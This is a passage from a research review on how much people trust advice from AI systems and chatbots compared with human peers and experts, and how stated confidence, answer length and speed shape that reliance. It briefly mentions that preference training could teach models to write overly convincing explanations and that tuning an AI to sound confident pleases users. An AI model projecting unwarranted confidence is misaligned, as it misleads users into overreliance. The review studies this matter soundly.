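In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2026) had students at Osaka University read 30 Japanese news articles, some partly or wholly written by an AI, and estimate how much of each a human had written. The 87 students who took part in 2023 and 2024 saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and then revised their own. Another 133 students took part in 2025 and saw estimates from GPT-4, from students in the earlier sessions or from academic linguists.

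In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed 311 students a year of a company's share prices and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. Each student was then offered one of three forecasts to buy: a machine-learning algorithm's forecast, the average forecast of 198 qualified financial analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students. In a second experiment, 201 people could buy forecasts from the algorithm or the analysts. Some read a detailed description of the source, and others read only the words "algorithm" or "human expert".

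The table shows the average weight people put on each source's advice. For the share-price experiments, it includes only people who obtained the advice and leaves out cases where they moved away from the advice or beyond it.

| Experiment | AI or algorithm | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 sessions | 0.59 | 0.33 | not tested |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 sessions | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
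| Hanaki and colleagues, first experiment | about 0.8 | 0.57 | about 0.8 |
| Hanaki and colleagues, second experiment, source described | 0.59 | not tested | 0.77 |
| Hanaki and colleagues, second experiment, source only named | 0.62 | not tested | 0.71 |

Participants gave the AI's advice more weight than students' advice in every comparison. The AI's advice got more weight than experts' only when different rounds of testing are compared (0.59 for ChatGPT in 2023–24 and 0.55 for the linguists in 2025), and students' opinions of AI may have changed in between. Among the students tested in 2025, the linguists' advice got slightly more weight than the AI's, and the difference was statistically significant.

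Other work shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Larkin and colleagues in which people changed their decisions more in response to human experts than to AI, in both medicine and finance. They also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which people making numerical estimates relied no more on AI than on their peers. Hanaki and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Önkal and colleagues in which people forecasting share prices gave identical advice less weight when it came from a statistical method rather than a human expert.

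How researchers describe an adviser also affects how much weight people give the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. That 16-point range is about as large as the gaps Logg and colleagues found between algorithms and strangers, so calling the human an expert could be enough to eliminate the extra weight people gave the algorithm.

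The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about city services with advice from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. One measure, which counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the person's first forecast, gave weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, respectively. Averaging each person's weight of advice instead gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which puts the human expert first. The first three weights were uncertain enough that they could all be equal. Everyone also saw the advisers and tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks could explain any difference in the weights.

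The woman asking about a cold remedy would probably give the chatbot's answer more weight than her friend's if he had no medical training. But he is a doctor, so the experiments give little reason to expect this, and some reason to expect that she would give his answer more weight.

### Whether the extra weight is a mistake

People may give an AI more weight than a human because they trust the human too little, as in the model. In Fu and Hanaki's first sessions, ChatGPT's estimates and the students' were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 100% means no error, they averaged 72.1% and 71.9%, and participants' own first estimates averaged about 71%. By a rough standard, an adviser about as good as oneself should get a weight of 0.5. Participants gave ChatGPT 0.09 more than that and their fellow students 0.17 less, so most of the gap came from undervaluing the students. If participants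 had trusted ChatGPT as little as they trusted each other, the weight they gave it would have been further from 0.5.

People can also give experts more weight than they deserve. The linguists' estimates were about 69% accurate, slightly worse than the students' or ChatGPT's, perhaps because Fu and Hanaki did not pay the linguists for accuracy. The 2025 participants still gave the linguists the most weight. These participants could not know how accurate each source was, and linguists sound like a sensible choice for judging who wrote a text.

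In the share-price experiment, by contrast, people clearly overvalued the algorithm. Hanaki and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points, where a perfect forecast earned 20 points. The computer drew a random price for each question. Anyone who had offered at least that much got the advice and paid the price drawn, so participants did best by offering exactly what they thought the advice was worth.

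| Source of advice | Average offer | Highest offer that would avoid an average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0 |
| Financial analysts | 4.21 | 1.94 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.11 |

Participants offered too much for forecasts from the algorithm, the analysts and the students. They offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the worst, though the difference between these offers and those for the analysts' forecasts could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Participants' own forecasts improved by an average of only 0.07 points when they received the algorithm's forecast, compared with 0.94 points for the analysts' and 1.21 for the students'. On questions where they received no advice, their forecasts improved by about 0.5 points.

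In the second experiment, participants who read the full descriptions made lower first offers, about 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts. They still paid more than the advice was worth, and lost more by buying from the algorithm than from the analysts. Offer size is also an unreliable sign of how far someone will follow the advice, since the two were unrelated for every source in the first experiment.

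Zhang's students, by contrast, gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved, and would have scored higher by trusting it more. In the model's terms, their e was negative, so a somewhat overconfident adviser could have helped them. The share-price forecasters were already giving a weight of about 0.8 to an algorithm that barely helped them, and a more confident algorithm could only have made their overreliance worse.

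## How confident people assume an AI is

Most advice doesn't include a probability that it is right. When the woman asks whether the cold remedy is safe with her tablets, a chatbot may answer yes and give three paragraphs of reasons. She has to judge how certain the answer is from its length, fluency and speed, and from what she already thinks of chatbots. If she assumes the chatbot is more confident than an equally accurate friend, and trusts that confidence, her prior trust error, e, is higher for the chatbot before either adviser has exaggerated.

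### A person and a machine making the same choices

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people think humans and artificial agents differ in confidence. They ran seven preregistered experiments, each with 52 to 113 people. In the first, participants saw pairs of grainy images and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another participant and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in every choice, from 0 to 100. They could see only which image was picked and how long the choice took. Colombatto and Fleming generated both sets of choices from the same earlier participant's accuracy and speed, so the robot and the person behaved alike.

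Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. Their average confidence rating was 55 for right answers and 45 for wrong ones, so the word "robot" made nearly as much difference as whether the answer was right. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy (d = 0.33) and more competent (d = 0.70).

Colombatto and Fleming then changed the behaviour, the description of the AI and the task.

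| Task | Description of the AI | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, at human speeds | robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding a pattern, at fast and regular speeds | robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding a pattern, at fast and regular speeds, with no picture of the AI or person | computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
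| Naming the emotion on a face | computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The gap was about 4 points on the population questions, and there was no significant difference on emotions. But the emotion results depended on which adviser people watched first. People who watched the algorithm first thought the person was more confident (73 compared with 69), and people who watched the person first thought the algorithm was (71 compared with 67). Some participants said afterwards that other people's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have raised their opinion of the algorithm.

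One explanation is that people expect machines to be better than humans at spotting patterns but not at reading faces, and assume that a more accurate adviser is also more confident. Colombatto and Fleming tested this by showing 57 people two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. They then made both algorithms right 65% of the time and stopped telling participants which answers were correct. Participants still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident, by 59 to 55. Believing that an algorithm is accurate can thus make it seem more confident, but the effect was small for a 25-point difference in past accuracy. Colombatto and Fleming suspect that people also generally tend to see AI as confident.

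As with any gap in trust, these ratings don't show which of the two sources people misjudged. The scale also ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", so a rating of 54 doesn't mean someone thought the robot had a 54% chance of being right.

Even a small gap could matter if it carried over to beliefs about accuracy. Suppose the woman judges her friend's accuracy correctly but overestimates the chatbot's by 4 points, the size of the gap on the population questions. Ten points of overconfidence would then add 0.018 to her loss with the chatbot and 0.010 to her loss with the friend, by the earlier formula with f = 2 and k = 1.

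### Acting on the impression

In another of the seven experiments, 52 people found the pattern themselves, saw which answer a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then change their own. They disagreed with the adviser on 36% of trials and switched on 30% of those. The two advisers were equally accurate, but the odds of switching were about four times as high when the adviser was an algorithm, equivalent to switching half the time rather than a fifth of the time.

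Participants in this experiment didn't rate the advisers' confidence. They may have followed the algorithm because it seemed more confident or because they thought it was better at the task. In the model, either reason would raise v, their estimate of the adviser's accuracy, and make them more vulnerable to any later exaggeration.

It is less clear how far the results apply to current chatbots. The robots and algorithms only picked an image, a country or an emotion, and gave no reasons, so participants may have relied heavily on the label. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can also judge it by the text. The label's influence weakened as participants watched more choices, though it didn't disappear.

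### Speed

Participants judged both people and robots to be more confident when they chose quickly, but speed affected ratings of the robot more. A chatbot that answers immediately might therefore seem more confident than a friend who stops to think.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) suggests that people rate a chatbot's answer lower when it appears almost instantly. The paper uses data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. When someone asked a question that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, and showing a stored one almost instantly. Across 265 texts, the same wording won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to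 call the instant version incorrect. The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable.

Longer waits don't seem to damage trust much either. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants took moderate pauses as a sign of deliberation, and their trust stayed high even when answers took 20 seconds. Neither study measured how confident people thought the chatbot was, or compared it with a human. But the results make it doubtful that chatbots seem confident just because they answer quickly.

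### Length and wording

There is better evidence that people judge an answer by its length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a language model assigned to its answer being correct, which users don't normally see, with readers' confidence in that answer. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

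The table shows two measures of how well confidence matched accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, across bands of similar confidence. Overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it. Discrimination again ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 10 | 15 | 14 |
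| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 26 | 29 | 17 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Discrimination, model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models had information about their own reliability that was missing from these explanations.

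Some of the overestimate probably comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of each model's confidence, which meant including many that were hard for it. GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated its score in the experiment by 22 points. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

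In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers had no explanation, only a few words on how sure the model was. Readers trusted longer explanations more but were no better at recognising mistakes, with discrimination of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

Length also sways people when the writer is human. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the content was the same. But chatbots tend to write more than people do. In the charity experiment described earlier, ChatGPT wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers. So someone who responds to length the same way whoever wrote the answer could still overrate the chatbot more.

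Developers often train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could teach models to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

The experiments also varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' estimates rose strongly with each step. The researchers then kept only the ratings where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that always matched the two. The results, shown as "matched wording" in the table, are better on both measures for all three models. The researchers tuned the cut-offs between the three phrases on the same ratings, which inflates the results. For GPT-3.5, though, averaging over all possible cut-offs still gave better results than the ordinary explanations did, with a calibration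 error of 20 points and discrimination of 0.65.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could give their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little for their excess trust to lower their accuracy much. Excess trust would matter more for a doctor or lawyer who might have answered correctly without the model.

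These results don't fully separate the effect of overconfident wording from the effect of what readers already believed about AI. "The answer is A" sounds certain even though it states no probability, so readers may have been responding partly to each. The experiments had no human advisers, so they can't show whether people would have judged the same explanations differently if they had come from a person.

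### Expecting the same accuracy from every AI

An experiment on detecting lies gives a more direct measure of e, because the AI gave only its answer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had 545 Americans read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants, two of them impostors, claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it.

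The researchers chose three sets of transcripts from an AI built on GPT-4, in which it had been right once, twice or three times out of five, and gave each participant one set. They told about half of the participants how well the AI had done. The others, who weren't told, expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever set they had. In the model's terms, e was about +0.40 for the set in which the AI was right 20% of the time, +0.20 for the 40% set, and zero for the 60% set.

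With the worst AI, participants who didn't know its record switched to its answer on 22% of transcripts, and their accuracy fell from about 31% to 26%. Those who knew its record switched on only 14%, and their accuracy barely changed. With the best AI, accuracy rose by about 10 points whether or not participants knew its record.

The benefit of telling people about an AI's record is uncertain. Those who knew the worst AI's record avoided a fall in accuracy, but they started lower than those who didn't, at about 25%, and finished no better, at 25%.

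Expecting 60% was reasonable, since the AI was right on 56% of all 132 transcripts from which the researchers made their selection. People lost out because they didn't know the AI did badly on the set they were given. The woman with the cold remedy could make the same mistake if she knew how often a chatbot was right about medicines in general but not that it was weak on drug interactions. Bhattacharya and colleagues didn't test human advisers, so their study doesn't show whether people would have expected just as much from an unknown person.

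### Feeling less sure of oneself

A machine partner may also lower people's confidence in their own judgment. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 people each made 576 judgments about which of two patches of dots was moving closer to the vertical. After each judgment, they said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer and could change their own. They believed the partner was another participant in some blocks of trials and a machine-learning algorithm in others. In fact, the researchers had programmed both to be equally accurate.

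Participants were sure of 59% of their first answers when they thought their partner was a machine, and 63% when they thought it was a person. They gave these ratings before seeing the partner's answer, and they were no less accurate with the machine. When the partner disagreed, they switched answers 54% of the time with the machine and 35% of the time with the person.

In the model, if a woman trusts a chatbot too much and also doubts herself because it is a machine, the two errors add together. The chatbot's overconfidence would then harm her more than either error alone would suggest.

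The extra switching helped in this case because the partners were right 90% of the time on average, while participants' first answers were right 76% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was 87% with the machine and 82% with the person. The same willingness to switch would have made them worse off with a partner less accurate than themselves.

The drop in self-confidence probably explains only a small part of the extra switching. Sanchez and colleagues found that believing the partner was a machine mostly affected participants' switching directly, regardless of how confident they were in their own answer. The study had only 14 participants, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

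People's self-confidence may rise again once they have used an AI's advice. It did in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, where participants planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Of the 200 who could choose whether to see an AI's plan, those who asked for it tended to be less confident in themselves beforehand. The researchers had deleted an important step from each AI plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

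## What an adviser's stated confidence does to decisions

When an adviser states a confidence level, such as "90% sure", the harm depends partly on how strongly the listener responds to it (k). Experimenters seldom measure how accurate people think the adviser is and usually record how often people follow the advice. In the model, that rate rises by f × k percentage points for each point of stated confidence. With f = 2, it rises by 2 points if people take the number at face value and by 1 point if they discount half the exaggeration.

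Stated confidence strongly affects how much people rely on both AI and human advisers. The experiments below don't show whether the effect is larger for AI or for humans, because each tested only one kind of adviser.

### The same AI at three levels of confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then switch. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42, 70% for another and 80% for the third. People working alone were right 65% of the time.

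After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one got this right, no better than guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. They had little evidence to judge by, because nobody had told them which answers were correct.

They then judged 30 more photographs.

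| | AI 60% confident | AI 70% confident | AI 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people switched to the AI's answer | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Share of the AI's right answers they switched to | 16.7% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Share of the AI's wrong answers they switched to | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Gain in accuracy over their first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

The top row seems to include only photographs on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The next two rows seem to also include photographs on which they already agreed, which is why the percentages are lower.

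Ten points of overconfidence lowered people's accuracy by 4.7 points, and ten points of underconfidence lowered it by 5.4. People accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and fewer right answers from the underconfident one. In the model, equal amounts of over- and underconfidence also cause equal losses when prior trust is correct (e = 0).

However, the loss was larger than the model predicts. With f = 2 and k = 1, ten points of overconfidence should lower accuracy by only 1 point. In the model, a more confident adviser persuades more people to switch to both right and wrong answers, but in this experiment nearly all the extra switching was to wrong answers. The AI's confidence varied by up to 15 points above or below its average, so that confidence may have been a better guide to whether an answer was right in some groups than in others.

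Overconfidence helped people in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, where the advice was usually much better than their own judgment. Here the AI was only 5 points more accurate than the participants, so they had much less to gain by following it more often.

### Warning people about miscalibration

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time, before the practice photographs, participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an example. During practice they learned whether each of their answers was right, and afterwards they saw the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly.

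People who were warned about an overconfident AI followed it less than people who weren't, but they weren't significantly more accurate. They switched to its answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% without the warning. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers (31.6%, down from 41.3%) but also fewer of its right ones (19.6%, down from 26.8%). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without the warning and 12.5 for people who knew their AI was calibrated.

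Participants seem to have taken poor calibration as a sign of poor accuracy. They rated their trust in the overconfident AI's predictions at 4.4 on a seven-point scale with the warning and 5.2 without it, although the AI was just as accurate. An ideal warning would lower k and leave e unchanged, but this one seems to have made e negative.

The example in the warning may be part of the reason. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the actual gap. A participant who subtracted 20 points from the AI's stated 80% would have concluded that it was right only 60% of the time, less often than the average person working alone.

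The warning didn't remove the harm from underconfidence either. People who read that their AI was more accurate than its stated confidence implied switched to its answer 44.9% of the time, not significantly more than the 40.5% without the warning. Their accuracy rose by 7.0 points, 5.5 points less than for people with the calibrated AI.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

Even if an AI's average confidence matches its accuracy, it can mislead people by expressing more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI was right on half of them, while people in a pilot study were right on about a quarter. The AI's stated confidence was high, moderate or slight.

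On eight puzzles the AI was either right and highly confident or wrong and slightly confident. On seven it was either right and slightly confident or wrong and highly confident, and on the remaining five it was moderately confident. Fregosi and colleagues call the eight "calibrated" and the seven "miscalibrated", but the difference between them is closer to what this report calls discrimination.

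People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven after they saw the AI's advice. Differences between the puzzles may explain some of this gap, because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice.

Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Their index, which equals 1 when the two are equally common, was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was slightly confident. A similar index compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. It was 0.53 with high AI confidence and 5.96 with slight confidence.

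People more often than not kept a right answer even when a highly confident AI disagreed, but they usually rejected right advice from an AI that sounded unsure. They also got most puzzles wrong at first, so they had many more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. Underconfidence can therefore be the more harmful error when the adviser knows much more than the person asking.

Participants also found the AI more useful when it sounded confident. On a four-point scale, they rated highly confident advice 2.48 on average and slightly confident advice 1.87. Matching the confidence to the correctness of the answer made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A developer who tuned an AI to please users could therefore gain more by making it sound confident than by making its confidence match its correctness.

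### Resistance to confident accusations

One experiment seems to show that people resist a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read statements about events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true. An invented AI lie detector rated each statement from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), with numbers further from zero meaning more confidence, and participants answered on the same scale. The more confident the AI's verdict was, the further participants' verdicts tended to be from it, especially when the AI called a statement a lie.

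This gap can grow even if people don't pay less attention to the AI. For example, someone who always answers 0 is 5 points away from a verdict of −5 and 45 points away from a verdict of −45. The gap grew with the AI's confidence only when the AI judged a statement to be a lie. When it judged a statement true, the gap didn't change significantly, which suggests that people's verdicts rose along with the AI's.

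Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest by default and that accusing someone of lying has bad social consequences. If so, k depends partly on what the adviser is confident about. Resisting the AI also made people less accurate when the AI was good. One version was right 89% of the time. Its scores ranked a true statement above a false one 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the scores of people who had seen its verdicts.

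### Adopting the AI's confidence

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own answers, as Li and colleagues found in the income experiment described earlier. The AI's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy of 80%, but participants working alone were right only 64% of the time.

People's confidence stayed closer to the AI's after the advice stopped, at least for the 40 questions they answered alone straight afterwards. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, the gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by about half a standard deviation while they worked with it (d = 0.53), and most of that change remained when they worked alone (d = 0.41). Among people who did get feedback, the gap shrank less (d = 0.32), and what remained afterwards could have been due to chance (d = 0.18). Li and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted for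 days or weeks.

People's confidence shifted even when they only watched the AI make decisions. Some became more confident and others less. But 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident about their own answers and still less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's level of confidence made their calibration worse. Even a calibrated AI can therefore make people overconfident if it is more accurate than they are.

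After seeing the advice, people matched the AI's confidence even more closely. The gap between their average confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 points for their first answers to 3.0 for their final answers. If the woman with the cold remedy did the same with an overconfident chatbot, she might see no need to ask a pharmacist. A human adviser might have the same effect, since Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's confidence converged when they made decisions together.

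### Confidence as a sign of human knowledge

People often assume that a more confident human adviser knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by showing college students two fictional financial advisers, one fairly well calibrated and the other overconfident, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the one experiment that tested it, his confidence also affected how many forecasts they thought he had got right.

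According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of participants said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although both advisers had been right about the same number of stocks.

The heuristic works well when confidence reflects knowledge. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues had pairs of students discuss which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. They secretly gave one student a target that made the answer fairly clear and the other a target midway between the two shapes. Each student earned 40p if both chose the right shape, 20p if both chose the same wrong one and nothing if they disagreed. The better-informed student prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. In a harder task, matching a police composite picture to one of nine faces, the figures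 were 61% and 32%.

Students with better evidence were also more confident, by 16 points for the shapes and 12 for the faces. But because Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence, these students could also give better reasons. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference in persuasion came from confidence.

Another experiment found similar effects whether the students talked face to face or typed messages. People can evidently convey confidence through words alone, as a chatbot usually has to.

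### Human advisers who exaggerate

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, isolated the effect of confidence by changing it without changing the advice. Their 377 participants estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-length pictures, named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was that it contained the true weight. His confidence averaged about 95% for some participants and 30% for others. His range was always right for half the participants and always wrong for the rest.

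When participants didn't learn how accurate the adviser was, they gave his advice a weight of 0.93 if he was confident and 0.60 if he wasn't, and his actual accuracy made no difference. When they saw after each photograph how close he had been, his confidence had no significant effect.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Some participants could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out how accurate the adviser was. Over five photographs, they did so an average of 0.63 times when he was confident and 1.58 times when he was not. An overconfident adviser may therefore go undetected for longer.

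Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people correct for an adviser's exaggerated confidence once they have seen it. In 120 rounds, sixty people watched two advisers guess which of two pictures showed a particular kind of alien, and saw the right answer each time. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying only on the advisers, who always disagreed. The advisers were equally accurate. Half the participants had a calibrated adviser and an underconfident one, and the rest had a calibrated adviser and an overconfident one.

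The advisers differed by about 15 points in how they expressed confidence, so to bet well, participants needed to prefer the underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one sounded at least 15 points surer. Instead, on average, they preferred the calibrated adviser even when the underconfident one sounded about 4 points surer. Underconfidence therefore left the adviser with less influence than he deserved, and 77% of participants said they would rather work with the calibrated adviser in future.

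Participants showed no such extra preference for the overconfident adviser. Stanciu and Fiser conclude that a more confident adviser has more influence only if he is also calibrated. But on average participants did not correct for the exaggeration. They sided with whoever sounded surer on each bet, much as if k were 1, when they should have discounted the overconfident adviser by 15 points. Stanciu and Fiser urge caution about this result because individuals varied widely.

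### Reliance per point of stated confidence

Only the city and body-weight experiments give a usable estimate of how much reliance rises with each point of stated confidence. Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in words, and the AI in the income experiment had only one average level of confidence. Price and Stone's students chose between advisers, as did Stanciu and Fiser's participants, who had no answers of their own to give up.

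In the table, a change of 0.01 in the weight of advice counts as one point.

| Experiment | Adviser | Stated confidence | Reliance | Change in reliance per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, no warning | AI | 60% to 70% | 40.5% to 57.0% switched | +1.6 |
| Cities, no warning | AI | 70% to 80% | 57.0% to 69.6% switched | +1.3 |
| Cities, calibration disclosed | AI | 70% to 80% | 58.8% to 46.1% switched | −1.3 |
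| Body weights, no feedback | human | 30% to 95% | weight of 0.60 to 0.93 | +0.5 |
| Body weights, feedback for sale | human | 30% to 95% | weight of 0.54 to 0.77 | +0.4 |
| Body weights, free feedback | human | 30% to 95% | weight of 0.63 to 0.72 | +0.1 (not significant) |

If f were 2, the two estimates for the AI without a warning would imply that k is between about 0.6 and 0.8. But f depends on how accurate participants thought they were on each photograph, which nobody measured.

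It is misleading to compare how strongly people seem to respond to the AI's confidence and to the human's, a difference of about three times, because the body-weight experiment limited how large the response to the human could be. Without feedback, participants already gave the unsure human adviser a weight of 60%. People rarely move past the advice, so the weight could rise by only about another 40 percentage points. Over a 65-point increase in confidence, that is at most about 0.6 percentage points of weight per point of confidence, so the experiment could not have produced a figure as high as 1.3 however strongly people responded.

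The experiments also measured different things. Participants choosing a city could only keep their answer or switch, while those estimating a weight could move part of the way. The range of confidence matters too, because people may respond strongly to a rise from 60% to 80% but hardly at all to one from 80% to 95%. The same percentage also means different things in the two tasks. A random guess would be right a third of the time with three cities but only 7% of the time with 14 weight ranges, so an adviser who is 30% sure of a range may still know a good deal.

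Participants estimating weights also read that their adviser had seen better photographs than they had, while those judging cities had no such assurance about the AI. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap, if any, is due to one adviser being an AI and the other a person. Circumstances can matter a great deal even with the same AI, since disclosing its calibration changed the figure from +1.3 to −1.3.

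A fair test would repeat the labelling experiments described earlier at several levels of stated confidence. If people followed the AI more than the human by the same amount at every level, that would suggest a difference in prior trust, e. If the gap widened as confidence rose, that would suggest a difference in responsiveness, k.

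## Experiments that give the same flawed advice from a human and from an algorithm

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give people the same flawed advice and change only its apparent source. In one experiment that also varied overconfidence, people followed an overconfident algorithm more than an equally overconfident person, but only when the adviser's confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. Of the experiments on other flaws, some found that people followed bad advice more when it came from an algorithm, some found no difference, and at least one found that people followed it more when it came from a person.

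### Equal overconfidence from a person and an algorithm

In a laboratory experiment, Chevrier and Massoni gave participants advice from human and algorithmic advisers. The advice came with confidence levels that varied in calibration and discrimination. Discrimination had the larger effect on how often participants adopted the advice and on how accurate they were afterwards. Calibration probably had some effect too, since a seminar notice for what appears to be the same project, Anthropo-Lab's *Impact of confidence in algorithmic and human advice perception*, reports that both qualities affected how far people followed advice.

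The source of the advice mattered only when the advice was overconfident and discrimination was high. In that case, participants were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from an equally overconfident person.

This comparison is central to the question, but it is hard to know how much weight to give the result. Chevrier and Massoni's abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and a difference of only two percentage points in adoption would hardly matter. The abstract also leaves out the task, the number of participants, how the experiment rewarded accuracy, and whether people who followed the overconfident algorithm earned less than those who followed the overconfident person.

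Suppose the experiment compared the two sources in four conditions, with high or low discrimination and with or without overconfidence. Even if the source made no difference in any of them, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result 19% of the time. And a significant difference in only one condition doesn't by itself show that the effect of the source varies between conditions.

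If the result is real, it looks more like a difference in responsiveness (k) than in prior trust (e). People who simply trusted algorithms more would also have followed a well-calibrated algorithm more than a well-calibrated person, and Chevrier and Massoni report no such difference. Participants seem instead to have discounted the person's exaggeration more than the algorithm's. Even a modest gap in k could matter, because the loss grows with its square when e is zero. With 20 points of overconfidence and f = 2, a k of 0.5 for the human gives a loss of 0.010, and a k of 0.7 for the algorithm gives a loss of 0.020. (These values of k are invented.)

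### Why good discrimination can make exaggeration persuasive

Suppose an adviser gives half his answers at 95% confidence and half at 75%. He is right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, so he is 15 points overconfident at both levels. A woman who consults him for a while notices that he is right more often when he is more confident. Her observation is correct and useful, and it gives her a reason to take his numbers seriously.

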